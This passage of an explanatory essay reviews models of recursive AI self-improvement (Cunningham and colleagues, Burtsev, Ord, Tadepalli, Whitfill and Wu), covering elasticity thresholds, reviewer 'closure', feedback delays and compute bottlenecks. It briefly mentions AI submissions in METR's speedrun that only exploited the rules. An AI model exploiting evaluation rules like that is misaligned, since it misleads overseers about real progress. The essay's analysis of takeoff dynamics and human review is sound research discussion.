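Cunningham and colleagues then split AI ability in two. Research ability (they call it "narrow") improves algorithms, and broad ability produces value in the rest of the economy. More efficient algorithms raise both, but only research ability feeds back into the search for better algorithms. Research ability therefore replaces "ability" in the condition for self-sustaining acceleration. In this model, AI that was bad at law and nursing could still set off such an acceleration.

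Whether broad ability would also accelerate depends on how much of each gain in efficiency reaches it. This pass-through is an elasticity, and it may change as algorithms improve. Its percentage change for each 1 per cent rise in efficiency is called a superelasticity. If the superelasticity is −0.2, each 1 per cent rise in efficiency weakens the pass-through by 0.2 per cent.

Broad ability accelerates only if the sum is still above 1 after adding the superelasticity. In the illustration, the superelasticity is −0.2, which lowers the sum from 1.14 to 0.94, so the algorithms accelerate but broad ability doesn't.

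| Doublings of efficiency so far | Growth rate of efficiency (start = 1) | Growth rate of broad ability (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.10 | 0.96 |
| 5 | 1.62 | 0.81 |
| 10 | 2.64 | 0.66 |

If these numbers never changed, algorithmic efficiency would become infinite in finite time, which is an intelligence explosion in the strict sense. But with a pass-through that started at 0.8, broad ability could never rise above about 55 times its starting level, however efficient the algorithms became.

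A shortage of data might weaken the pass-through. As Transformer explains, an AI can write many mathematics problems, keep those whose answers it can verify and train the next model on them. This works because checking an answer is easier than finding it, but much other work has no such check. Cunningham and colleagues find it plausible that ordinary growth in models could produce superhuman skill at improving algorithms without producing similar skill at other practical work, since computers already beat people at many well-defined optimisation problems.

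The paper also describes its clean division between research ability and broad ability as a strong simplification. A "narrow" acceleration would probably extend to any work that is easy to verify, including much of mathematics and programming, so it would affect the economy, but very unevenly.

### Growth spurts

AI may also be good at improving some parts of model training and bad at others. Suppose that training involves two necessary steps, with efficiencies A1 and A2, and that their computing costs add up. Since efficiency is the inverse of cost, overall efficiency A is given by

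1/A = 1/A1 + 1/A2.

If AI can improve only the second step, A1 stays at 1.

| A2 | Overall efficiency A | Rise in A from a further 1 per cent rise in A2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 per cent |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.09 per cent |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.01 per cent |

A hundredfold improvement in the second step doesn't quite double overall efficiency. The AI loop passes through the last column, so it weakens almost to nothing, and a process that had been accelerating slows down. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt, and it ends unless AI also starts to improve the first step.

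A spurt can also end because what AI is improving can't get much better. If a kernel already uses half of a chip's capacity, it can become at most twice as fast. Other algorithms have improved by factors of thousands and may still improve much more.

The economists expect AI to help most where testing an idea takes few resources, such as making a finished model run faster. They expect it to help less with the basic design of neural networks, where testing takes far more. AlphaEvolve's faster kernel fits this pattern. It was easy to test but reduced Gemini's training time only slightly.

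As with Amdahl's law, the size of a spurt depends on the share of the cost that AI can reduce. In the table that share is half, which limits the gain to a factor of two, but a larger share would allow a much larger gain.

### The 15 per cent threshold

To compare the condition with real data, Cunningham and colleagues measure AI ability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines models' results on many tests into a single scale. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 1 point more than Claude Opus 4.7 and 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. They rearrange the condition into three factors:

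returns to research × research gain per index point × index points per unit of efficiency > 1.

The economists set the returns to research at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research effort had both been growing about threefold a year. The last factor is about 6.5 on a logarithmic scale, so doubling a model's training compute adds about 4.5 points to its score. They assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds just as much.

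They have almost no direct evidence for the middle factor, so they calculate the minimum it would have to be, which is 1 / 6.5, or about 0.15. This means that one more index point would have to make AI research at least 15 per cent more productive.

With returns of 1, each doubling of efficiency takes twice as much research as the last. Each doubling also makes the AI about 4.5 points better. If the next doubling is to take no longer than the last, those 4.5 points must double the pace of research, so each point must speed it up by roughly 15 per cent.

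For comparison, the economists roughly estimate the actual gain. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out, studies hadn't clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. Early in 2026, Anthropic staff said in a survey that AI made them about 4 times as productive. A fourfold rise over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point, compounded.

At 9 per cent, doubling efficiency would speed up research by a little under half. If staff and computing power stayed fixed, each doubling would take about a third longer than the last, so the loop would help a good deal but would not sustain an acceleration.

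### How firm the two figures are

Two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" in a note for METR and describe it as a first draft. The threshold itself moves a lot with the assumed speed of algorithmic progress, for which the paper cites several estimates. If research effort triples each year in every case, the results are as follows:

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Returns to research | Gain needed per index point |
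|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 0.83 | 18 per cent |
| 3-fold (used in the paper) | 1.00 | 15 per cent |
| 3.5-fold | 1.14 | 13 per cent |
| 10-fold | 2.10 | 7 per cent |

The last estimate would put the threshold below 9 per cent and reverse the conclusion. But research effort may be growing faster than threefold, which would raise the threshold again. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used to run AI for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months.

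The 9 per cent is probably too high. Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold gain very likely an overestimate. The calculation also combines figures for different models, since the fourfold gain comes from a survey about Claude Mythos Preview and the 16 points belong to Opus 4.8. Staff surveys are also weak evidence. METR (2026) gave little weight to one in an earlier Anthropic report, partly because of its small sample, the framing of its questions, and the difficulty people have judging their own productivity.

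A larger problem, which the economists mention only briefly, is that research needs more than labour. Making engineers four times as productive doesn't make research four times as productive if the experiments take as much computing power as before. The paper includes an estimate that researchers' salaries make up about a third of the cost of developing a model. If labour contributes a third of research effort, a fourfold gain in labour productivity raises the total by only 59 per cent, or about 3 per cent per index point, which is well below every threshold in the table.

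It also brings the result closer to that of Ramez Naam, who doubts that AI progress will run away. Citing the same model, Naam (2026) estimates in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the loop has between a tenth and a fifth of the strength it would need to sustain itself. The ratio of 3 per cent to 15 per cent, about a fifth, is at the top of that range.

It is unclear how much a shortage of computing power would hold back plentiful AI labour. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how easily labour and research compute can replace each other, using data on four AI companies from 2014 to 2024. Both also co-wrote the later paper, which calls these findings inconclusive.

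The paper also suggests estimating the gain per point from how companies spend their research budgets. A company that spends well will spend on each input in proportion to what it contributes, so the share spent on running AI researchers indicates how much they contribute. According to estimates from 2023, one index point is worth about as much as running 15 to 30 per cent more copies of the same AI. AI researchers would then reach the threshold only if they were useful enough to justify at least half of the research budget at the higher estimate, or essentially all of it at the lower one. Companies don't publish this share, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is still low.

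These figures are averages over a period when AI was getting more useful. The economists point out that moving from GPT-4 to GPT-5 did much more for research than moving from GPT-1 to GPT-2. If staff had gone from twice to 4 times as productive over the last 4 of the 16 points, the gain over those 4 would be 19 per cent a point, while the average over all 16 would still be 9 per cent.

Later reports suggest the gain is rising. In November 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic staff with access to its best internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be unaided, twice what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. A doubling meets the 15 per cent threshold if the newer model is less than about five points better, but these figures come from informal polls that measure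 only labour.

The assumption that better algorithms can substitute for more training compute may also fail. Some research the economists cite finds that algorithms have improved faster for very large models than for small ones. In an extreme version, a better algorithm helps only if there is enough computing power to use it, so ability stops rising when computing power does. That would end a runaway based on software alone. The economists reasonably reply that researchers may have found such algorithms because computing power kept growing, and would look for different ones if it stopped.

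I would put more weight on the method than on either percentage.

### What the model assumes about broad ability

Broad ability drops out of the condition because Cunningham and colleagues assume, in this version of the model, that it doesn't contribute to research. Anyone who thinks general intelligence must come first can accept all of the algebra and reject that assumption. Cunningham and colleagues separately model a loop in which useful AI earns money that buys more computing power.

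Suppose instead that research draws equally on both kinds of ability, so that the 0.8 in the illustration splits into 0.4 and 0.4. If efficiency raises both equally well, the sum is the same as before:

0.5 + (0.4 × 0.8) + (0.4 × 0.8) = 1.14.

If the pass-through to broad ability falls from 0.8 to 0.2, the sum becomes 0.5 + 0.32 + 0.08 = 0.90, and the algorithms also stop accelerating. A weak pass-through to broad ability now prevents the runaway, which it did not do in the original model.

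The calibration uses one index for both kinds of ability, so it can't show which version is right. The economists' best guess is that the superelasticity is close to zero, since index scores have risen steadily with the logarithm of computing power. But the index consists of test results, and a model's scores can keep rising while its usefulness in messier work grows more slowly.

There is some evidence of such a gap. METR found in November 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. But much of the evidence came from tasks with clear answers, and Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the finding may not carry over to more complex work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data published by OpenAI and Google to argue that AI handles much shorter tasks in the companies' real work than benchmarks imply.

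Naam's evidence shows AI's skill at tests running ahead of its practical skill, as the idea of a narrow acceleration predicts. But the practical work includes AI research, so the feedback loop may need the ability that lags. Cunningham and colleagues allow for this, suggesting that AI research agents might keep improving benchmark scores while lacking the "vision" or "taste" to find major breakthroughs. In their note for METR, two of them add that the evidence for this kind of limit isn't overwhelming, and that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

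Accelerating AI research could also close the gap between research ability and broad ability. An AI that was good only at raising test scores might, in doing so, discover an algorithm that learns from very few examples and keeps learning while people use it. Such an algorithm could learn law or nursing despite the shortage of training data in those fields. The acceleration would then have produced broad ability, and with it something like AGI.

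## A 2026 model in which the threshold depends on how research is organised

When an AI system finds a better training method, the method improves the system's successor only after somebody has checked it, tested it in a larger model and used it in the next training run. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), by Mikhail Burtsev, a fellow at the London Institute for Mathematical Sciences, treats these steps as a separate part of the feedback loop. In his model, AI research becomes self-amplifying when the gains that survive these steps outweigh the growing difficulty of the work. That threshold need not coincide with AGI or any other particular level of capability.

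### The reproduction number

Epidemiologists use "reproduction number" for the average number of people each infected person goes on to infect. An outbreak grows if the number is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1. Burtsev defines a similar number for improvements in AI research:

reproduction number = operational closure × recursive gain / hardening.

Recursive gain is how much a small rise in AI capability would increase research productivity if every useful result reached the next system. Operational closure is the share of that gain that reaches the next system after review, testing and training. Hardening is how much the same rise in capability lowers productivity because the remaining improvements are harder to find.

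If the reproduction number is 1.1, an improvement worth 100 units leads to others worth 110 units in the next development cycle and 121 in the one after. If it is 0.9, the later improvements are worth 90 and then 81, and they continue to shrink. Leaving delays aside, this is the elasticity condition in another form. The earlier illustration, with an AI loop of 0.64 and a self-feedback of 0.5, has a reproduction number of 0.64 / (1 − 0.5) = 1.28.

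A number above 1 means only that gains are amplifying at that stage of the research. In Burtsev's model, the number falls as AI runs out of improvements that are easy to find, just as an outbreak slows when it runs out of people to infect. Amplification can therefore end without growth becoming unlimited. Cunningham and colleagues think even a temporary self-sustaining acceleration would be notable.

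Even if the number is below 1, the loop can make progress much faster. If it stayed at 0.9, the original 100 units and everything that followed from them would add up to 1,000. Progress would still depend on a steady supply of new improvements from outside the loop.

### Amplification that ends before AGI

Burtsev measures capability, x, on a scale where 0 is today's AI and 1 is the most that the current approach to AI research can achieve. He assumes that AGI is at 0.5 and that superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, is at 0.8.

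He sets hardening at 2 / (1 − x), where 2 is the "hardening exponent". Research is therefore twice as hard to advance at the AGI mark as it is today, by this measure, and hardening grows without limit as x approaches 1. Closure is 1 / (1 + e^(−10x)), where 10 sets how steeply it rises. Putting these into the definition gives

reproduction number = recursive gain × closure × (1 − x) / 2.

In Burtsev's "weak" scenario, the recursive gain is 3. The last column below shows what would happen if strict reviewers held closure at 0.6 once it reached that level.

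| Capability (x) | Closure | Reproduction number | Reproduction number with closure held at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (today) | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.1 | 0.73 | 0.99 | 0.81 |
| 0.2 | 0.88 | 1.06 | 0.72 |
| 0.3 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.63 |
| 0.5 (AGI) | 0.99 | 0.74 | 0.45 |

Without the strict review, amplification begins just after 0.1 and ends at about 0.3, well before AGI. At first, closure rises quickly enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of the research. By 0.3 nearly every useful result reaches the next system, so closure can't rise much further, but the research keeps getting harder.

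With closure held at 0.6, the number peaks at about 0.86. Any ceiling on closure below about 0.75 would also keep the number below 1. The AI and the difficulty of the research are the same in both cases, so whether gains amplify here depends on how a laboratory handles its results.

Strict review has less effect if the recursive gain is larger. With a gain of 15, the highest in Burtsev's main scenarios, reviewers would have to stop about 87 per cent of the useful gains to keep the number below 1, even at today's capability. It's hard to imagine a company paying for research and then discarding that much of it.

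### Closure with people involved

Closure is different from automation. Suppose reviewers accept three quarters of the useful gains that AI finds, and four fifths of those survive large tests and reach the next training run. Closure is then 0.75 × 0.8, or 0.6. The same people could raise it to 0.9 by testing more results and losing fewer of them. A laboratory with no people might have low closure if its automatic tests rejected good ideas or let through faults that later ruined a training run.

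The 70 per cent acceptance rate in METR's speedrun gives a rough idea of the review step. Rejecting ideas that only exploited the rules wouldn't lower closure, because those ideas would never have improved a later system. Good reviewers may therefore strengthen the loop. Live Science reports that Chinese researchers who published a paper on self-improving AI in September 2026 thought people might have to supervise the process to make sure that each round brought a meaningful gain.

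In *Lossy self-improvement*, an essay in the newsletter Interconnects, Nathan Lambert argues that recursive self-improvement requires a closed loop that amplifies itself and keeps running "without losing efficiency". He expects friction to cause large losses, and progress to look more linear than exponential in hindsight.

Burtsev's condition is less demanding than Lambert's. With a recursive gain of 6, the number would still start at 1.5 even if half of the potential gain were lost. But Lambert also expects more loss and repetition as companies put more computing power and agents into a problem. If he is right, closure could fall as AI research expands, whereas Burtsev assumes it rises.

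### The delay before a gain returns

A better system can't help with research until people or other programs start using it. Burtsev sets this feedback delay at half a year in his main scenarios. The delay doesn't affect whether the reproduction number is above 1, but it limits how fast gains can amplify. The maximum rate is

ln(reproduction number) / delay.

In the weak scenario, the reproduction number peaks at 1.06. A half-year delay allows two cycles a year, so gains at that peak grow by at most 12 per cent a year (1.06 × 1.06 = 1.12). They would take about six years to double if the number stayed at 1.06. With a three-month delay, gains could grow by up to 26 per cent a year. With a reproduction number of 2 and a half-year delay, they could quadruple every year.

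A review that stops 40 per cent of useful gains therefore lowers the number and may bring it below 1, whereas a review that approves everything after an extra six months leaves the number unchanged but halves the maximum rate. A temporary pause like those that AI companies tried in 2026 also only adds delay, unless the company uses the time to change its rules for accepting results.

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Toby Ord of Oxford University calls the delay the generation time and compares it to the time sound takes to travel from a loudspeaker back to a microphone. If they are 30 metres apart, the volume rises in steps about a tenth of a second apart. If the delay has a fixed minimum, only a finite number of steps fit into any finite period. Each step adds a finite amount, so capability can't become infinite in finite time, however large the steps are. Burtsev's fixed delay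 is therefore enough by itself to rule out an intelligence explosion in this strict sense.

Different parts of AI research also have very different delays. According to Ord, redesigning the software around a model can take seconds, finding a better way to train it can take months, and replacing the technology that prints the most advanced chips can take decades. He thinks the fastest loops would soon run out of improvements if everything else stayed the same. He suggests governments might require leading laboratories to report their generation times, especially for training.

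Progress could be too fast to manage even with a slow or weak loop. Ord points out that if AI simply made research ten times faster, every year would bring a decade of progress, with many of the same dangers as an intelligence explosion. In Burtsev's model, more research effort speeds up progress without changing the reproduction number.

### Laboratories that share improvements

Two laboratories can amplify each other's gains even if neither can amplify its own. Suppose each has a reproduction number of 0.7, and each gain in one also produces 0.4 times as much improvement in the other during the next cycle. The laboratories might share their results by publishing papers or releasing their models.

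If laboratory A makes a gain worth 100 units and shares nothing, its next three gains are 70, 49 and 34. If A and laboratory B share their gains, A gains 70 units in the next cycle and B gains 40, a total of 110. In the following cycle, A gains 65 and B gains 56, a total of 121. Together, the two laboratories have a reproduction number of 0.7 + 0.4 = 1.1.

The improvements have to travel in both directions. For two laboratories with the same number of their own, the combined number is

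own number + √(transfer from A to B × transfer from B to A).

If A publishes everything and B publishes nothing, the second term is zero and the combined number remains 0.7. B gets more out of each of A's discoveries, but nothing returns to A. For larger groups, Burtsev puts all the transfers into a matrix, whose spectral radius is the growth factor for the whole group. With three laboratories at 0.7, transfers of only 0.2 between each pair would raise the group's growth factor to 1.1.

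A regulator who examined each company separately could therefore find them all below 1 even if the industry as a whole was above 1. However, a laboratory gains little from an idea it already has, so sharing may add less than this arithmetic suggests if laboratories tend to find the same things, as the AI models in Prime Intellect's tests did.

### The scenarios in years

Burtsev turns these quantities into dates by assuming that AGI would arrive in 2050, 24 years after 2026, if AI did not contribute to its own development. He then changes only the recursive gain.

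| Scenario | Recursive gain | Highest reproduction number | Years to AGI | Years to superintelligence | Years between them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 0 | 0 | 24.0 | 96.0 | 72.0 |
| Smooth scaling | 0.5 | 0.18 | 21.4 | 74.1 | 52.8 |
| Weak | 3 | 1.06 | 12.9 | 24.7 | 11.8 |
| Transient takeoff | 6 | 2.11 | 8.4 | 11.1 | 2.7 |
| Rapid transition | 15 | 5.29 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 0.45 |

In the smooth scaling scenario, the number stays well below 1, yet superintelligence arrives about 22 years earlier than it would without feedback. AGI arrives less than three years earlier, because the effects of feedback have had less time to accumulate. In the weak scenario, AGI arrives 11 years earlier even though the number barely passes 1. There is no sudden change when it passes 1, and people working in the laboratory might not notice.

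In the two strongest scenarios, AI research is already self-amplifying, with reproduction numbers of 1.5 and 3.75 at today's capability. Amplification continues past AGI in both, but it ends before superintelligence with a gain of 6 and continues past it with a gain of 15.

Burtsev also compares three ways of organising the industry. "Research effort" here is relative to the weak scenario.

| Organisation | Research effort | Delay | Years to AGI | Years to superintelligence | Years between them |
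|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed laboratories | 1.0 | 0.3 years | 10.4 | 16.5 | 6.1 |
| Open ecosystem | 0.8 | 0.5 years | 9.8 | 12.6 | 2.8 |
| Global competition | 1.2 | 1 year | 9.0 | 13.4 | 4.5 |

The leading closed laboratory starts with a number of exactly 1 and shares little. In the open ecosystem, three developers each have a number below 1 and share a great deal. In global competition, rival blocs each have a number below 1, but their combined number is about 1.15 because some improvements spread between them.

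In the model, global competition reaches AGI first, but the open ecosystem reaches superintelligence first, with a third less research effort. This illustrates what sharing can do, but it isn't a fair test of openness because effort, delay and the strength of each laboratory's own loop all differ between the cases.

A shortage of computing power can delay these dates without changing the reproduction number. Burtsev supposes that superintelligence needs 100 times as much computing power as AGI, and that the supply grows by about 28 per cent a year. In the weak scenario, if the world has eight times the computing power AGI needs when AGI arrives, the supply never delays progress. If it has only twice what AGI needs, the gap between AGI and superintelligence grows from about 12 years to nearly 16. More computing power could also raise the reproduction number if it made experiments faster or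 let more results through, but he leaves that out of these calculations.

### What the assumptions decide

Burtsev acknowledges that nobody has measured recursive gain, closure or hardening, and presents the dates as illustrations of different assumptions. His gains range from 0.5 to 15, which moves AGI from more than 21 years away to less than five. If the gain in the weak scenario were 2.8 instead of 3, the number would peak at 0.99 and no amplification would occur. Ord warns that a small difference near such a boundary can change the long-run outcome, while measurements of AI capability are rough. He adds that without strong assumptions about how the process will develop, no measurement over a limited period can confirm or rule out an explosion.

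The baseline date is questionable too. Burtsev takes 2050 from a survey of experts and treats it as the date AGI would arrive if AI did not help with the research. But the experts were predicting when AGI would actually arrive, and many of them presumably expected AI to help. If so, the scenarios count that help twice and their dates are too early.

AGI's place on the scale matters even more to the claim that amplification can begin before AGI. If Burtsev had put AGI at 0.1, amplification in the weak scenario would begin just after AGI. Anyone who agrees with Greg Brockman that AGI has already arrived would have to put it at 0. The formula doesn't contain AGI, so the model can show that a threshold before AGI is mathematically possible, but not whether a real laboratory could reach one without general intelligence.

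The upper limit of the scale may also rise, because Burtsev allows for new designs or methods that open up further improvements. If a breakthrough in the weak scenario raised the limit from 1 to 1.2 just as AI reached the AGI mark, the reproduction number would rise from 0.74 to 1.04 and amplification would start again. His result of a single short episode therefore holds only while the research approach stays the same.

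General intelligence could still be necessary if closure depends on it. Burtsev assumes that closure rises smoothly with a single measure of capability. Unlike Cunningham and colleagues, he doesn't separate research ability from broad ability, and he doesn't explain which abilities raise closure. They might include the research judgement that, according to the argument for AGI, only a machine with nearly the full range of human abilities could have.

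Suppose closure stays at today's 0.5 until AI reaches the AGI mark, then jumps to 1. With a recursive gain of 3, the number is 0.38 just before AGI and 0.75 just after it, so the weak scenario's early amplification disappears. With a gain of 6, the number is 1.5 from the start, and amplification begins without AGI. People could also raise closure by reviewing and testing results more effectively, but they would have to keep up as AI produced more results.

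## How computing power is divided, and three kinds of intelligence explosion

Testing ideas, training models, running AI researchers and serving customers all use the same kinds of chips, so a company that gives more chips to one job has fewer for the others. OpenAI spent almost $7 billion on computing power in 2024. Epoch AI estimated how the company divided it, using press reports of documents that OpenAI had shown investors.

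| Use | Spending in 2024 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Final training runs of released models | about $0.5 billion | 7 per cent |
| Other research and development | about $4.5 billion | 66 per cent |
| Running models for users | $1.8 billion | 26 per cent |

Final training runs, which produce the released models, took only about a tenth of OpenAI's computing budget for research and development. The rest went to experiments, artificial training data, and models that the company never released.

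The estimate is rough. The documents date from September 2024, so they include projections for the end of the year, and it isn't clear how OpenAI separates "training" from "research" in its accounts. Epoch AI also estimated the cost of the GPT-4.5 run from the likely number of chips (40,000 to 100,000), their hourly price and the length of the run. If all three were at the top of their ranges, the run would have cost about $1.2 billion, still less than a quarter of the research and development total.

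Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, found the same pattern at two much smaller Chinese companies that had disclosed their spending when they went public. Final runs took 12.3 per cent of the research computing budget at Z.ai and 22.6 per cent at MiniMax. Z.ai's low figure doesn't fit the idea that companies following the leaders need fewer experiments because they can see what has already worked. All these figures are shares of money. Experiments probably make up a smaller share of the actual calculations, because they leave chips idle more often than final runs do.

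### The developer's choices

A larger final training run gives the company a more capable model this year, while experiments give it better algorithms for later models. Serving customers brings in money. AI systems that do research produce ideas and code, but many of their ideas need testing, so running more of these systems also increases the demand for experiments.

Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips. It uses 10,000 to run AI researchers, 40,000 for their experiments and 50,000 for training and customers. Then better software lets the same 10,000 chips run twice as many researchers. If each researcher still needs as many experiments, the experiments require 80,000 chips, which leaves only 10,000 for training and customers. The developer can accept a weaker model and less revenue, or it can leave half of the researchers' ideas untested.

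Companies change how they divide their computing power. OpenAI had increased training compute about a hundredfold with each numbered generation of GPT, but Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* predicts that a leading company that automates its research will use 35 per cent of its computing power for experiments, 20 per cent for generating artificial data and only 5 to 10 per cent for running the AI researchers.

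### Three kinds of explosion

Forethought distinguishes three kinds of intelligence explosion by how much of the technology behind AI improves itself. The first involves only software, the second adds chip technology, and the third adds the whole industrial chain that produces chips.

| Kind | What AI has to do | Abilities it needs | Who decides on the investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Improve algorithms, data and training methods | Skill at AI research | One AI company |
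| AI technology | The same, and invent better chips and ways to make them | Also physics, materials science and engineering | AI companies, chip designers, equipment makers and their investors |
| Industrial chain | The same, and build factories, power stations, robots and chips | Also most kinds of industrial and physical work | Thousands of companies, investors and governments |

A single company could decide to attempt a software explosion with the chips it already has. Whether its AI would need general intelligence depends on whether research judgement can exist without most other human abilities.

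Improving chip technology takes a wider range of skills than improving software, and much of the testing is physical. AlphaEvolve can check a faster kernel by running it, but somebody has to manufacture a new kind of transistor before anyone can measure it. An AI company also can't make the investment alone, since one firm typically designs a chip, another manufactures it and others supply the manufacturing machines. These constraints make the loop slower than one in software.

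Only the industrial explosion clearly requires something close to AGI. It also requires physical work, which definitions of AGI such as Mollick's leave out. Drexler's point still applies, though, because many specialised systems and robots could share the work.

The loops can also reinforce one another before AI has automated all of them. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, modelled research in several connected sectors, where progress in one helps the others and economic growth pays for more research. In a simple simulation based on recent trends, fully automating software research and just 5 per cent of the work in other sectors led to a singularity within six years. If that is right, AI could contribute to a much wider explosion while it was still of little use outside software, although fully automating software research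 is a demanding condition.

### Estimates of the returns to software research

Even full automation leads to a software explosion only if the returns to research, r, are high enough. Researchers usually estimate r by comparing how fast efficiency and research effort grow. If efficiency doubles every eight months while research effort doubles every twelve, each doubling of effort brings 1.5 doublings of efficiency, so r is 1.5.

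Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson of Forethought made this comparison in 2025 for several areas of machine learning and computer science, measuring effort by the number of human researchers. They estimated r at 1 to 4. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) compares a new estimate with theirs and with those of Davidson and Thomas Houlden, Ege Erdil and colleagues, and Ho and Whitfill.

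| Estimate by | Based on | Central value of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | Several areas of software | none given | 1 to 4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly the cost of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

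Most of the central values are above 1, but four of the six ranges extend below it. In the earlier toy model, ten doublings of efficiency would take about 17 months at the top of Tadepalli's range and more than a thousand years at the bottom. At his central value they would take just over four years, compared with five years for ordinary exponential growth. An r slightly above 1 would therefore produce an explosion in the strict sense, but for years it would hardly look like one.

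Earlier estimates for AI mostly used the computing power needed to *train* a model. Tadepalli argues that the power needed to *run* one matters more here, because it determines how many AI researchers a fixed set of chips can run. His main evidence is the falling cost of reaching a given score on a test of graduate-level science questions. This evidence comes from a small set of publicly released models over a short period, so he combines it with three estimates based on training. He estimates that efficiency rises about 2.5-fold a year, while the staff of leading laboratories grows about 2.4-fold.

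### Human tasks that shrink but never disappear

Tadepalli's model also changes an earlier conclusion, because it allows a strict explosion without full automation. People always keep some tasks in the model, but their share keeps falling, and efficiency can become infinite in finite time if that share falls fast enough. This can't happen if people permanently keep even 1 per cent of the research.

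To estimate how fast it falls, he uses METR's time horizon, the length of task (measured by how long a skilled person takes) that an AI completes successfully half the time. Since 2023 this horizon has doubled about every 131 days. Tadepalli calculates from the lengths of METR's 96 tasks that each doubling lets AI take over about 60 per cent of the work that only people could do before. He counts only the 46 per cent of the horizon's growth that comes from better algorithms, because a software explosion has to work without additional chips.

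On these figures, each doubling of research effort divides the human share of the work by about 2.5. If people had to do half of the research now, their share would fall to 20 per cent after one doubling, 8 per cent after two and 3.2 per cent after three, but it would never reach zero.

In this model, a software explosion requires both a quickly shrinking share of tasks done by humans and efficiency returns above 1. If only efficiency improves, the tasks left to humans limit overall progress, and if only the range of automated tasks grows, a fixed number of AI researchers has to cover more and more work.

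Tadepalli drew 200,000 sets of values from the ranges in the evidence. Both conditions held in 49 per cent of them, and in another 37 per cent only the efficiency condition was not met. He warns that 49 per cent isn't the probability of an explosion. A more robust result is that efficiency was the weaker condition in 80 per cent of the draws. This suggests that the amount of research AI can do on fixed chips is more likely to be the obstacle than the range of tasks it can do.

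That result assumes that a task's difficulty can be measured by how long it takes. An AI might complete a month of programming but be unable to make a five-minute decision about which project to start. If such short decisions require general intelligence, the human share will stop shrinking much earlier than the time horizon would lead us to expect, and there will again be reason to think that an intelligence explosion requires AGI.

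### When experiments run short

Tadepalli deliberately leaves out the computing power that experiments need. He considers only the compute that runs AI researchers, so they never wait for chips to test an idea. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* lists limits on data and on compute for experiments among the things that could slow software progress.

How serious this is depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. Enough extra researchers can make up for a shortage of computing power if the elasticity is above 1, but not if it is below 1. In the following table, researchers and experimental compute are assumed to contribute equally at the start, and the amount of compute then stays fixed.

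| Elasticity of substitution | Research effort with 10 times the researchers | With 100 times | With 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 4.6 times | 35 times | 330 times |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 10 times | 32 times |
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 1.98 times | 2.0 times |
| 0 | no change | no change | no change |

With an elasticity of 0.5, even an unlimited number of AI researchers could at most double the research effort. Whitfill and Wu show that when the elasticity is below 1, a software explosion is possible only if discoveries already make further discoveries easy enough for a fixed team of people to cause an explosion without AI. They consider this condition fairly implausible.

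At exactly 1, a software explosion is possible but needs higher returns. If researchers contribute half of the research effort, r has to be above 2 instead of above 1, and none of the central estimates is that high. The progress attributed to researchers in those estimates may also have come partly from computing power, since laboratories were adding chips as well as staff.

To estimate the elasticity, Whitfill and Wu collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, a period when computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. If the companies responded by using far more computing power per researcher, that would suggest that one can replace the other. The estimated elasticity was 2.58 when they counted computing power directly. When they instead counted how many experiments close to the size of the latest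 models that computing power could run, the estimate was −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

A simplified example shows how the same history can support both results. Suppose pay and staff numbers don't change, computing power becomes ten times cheaper, and a company buys a hundred times as much of it for research. Compute per researcher has risen a hundredfold after a tenfold fall in price, which gives an elasticity of 2. But if the leading models have also become a hundred times larger, the company can run only as many full-size experiments as before, and each costs ten times as much. It hasn't replaced any experiments with extra staff despite the higher price, so the elasticity is 0.

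The data can't show which way of counting is right, partly because Whitfill and Wu didn't have figures for the computing power used for research. They assumed that every company in every year used a third as much for research as for training, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption nearly guarantees that the number of full-size experiments looks constant, as they acknowledge in a footnote. The estimate of zero is therefore weak evidence that experiments are irreplaceable.

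The higher figure is also uncertain. It fell from 2.58 to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of computing power differently. They describe the results of such checks as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below 1, the threshold that matters most. It is still close enough to 1 that the data can't rule out a value just above it.

Forethought responds to the experiment bottleneck by arguing that better algorithms have historically made experiments and training runs more efficient, so a fixed set of chips could run more experiments as software improved. This doesn't help in Whitfill and Wu's second model, where better algorithms make experiments and the full training run more efficient by the same proportion, so a full-size experiment still takes the same share of the chips. Forethought's argument works if researchers can learn what they need from models much smaller than the latest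 one.

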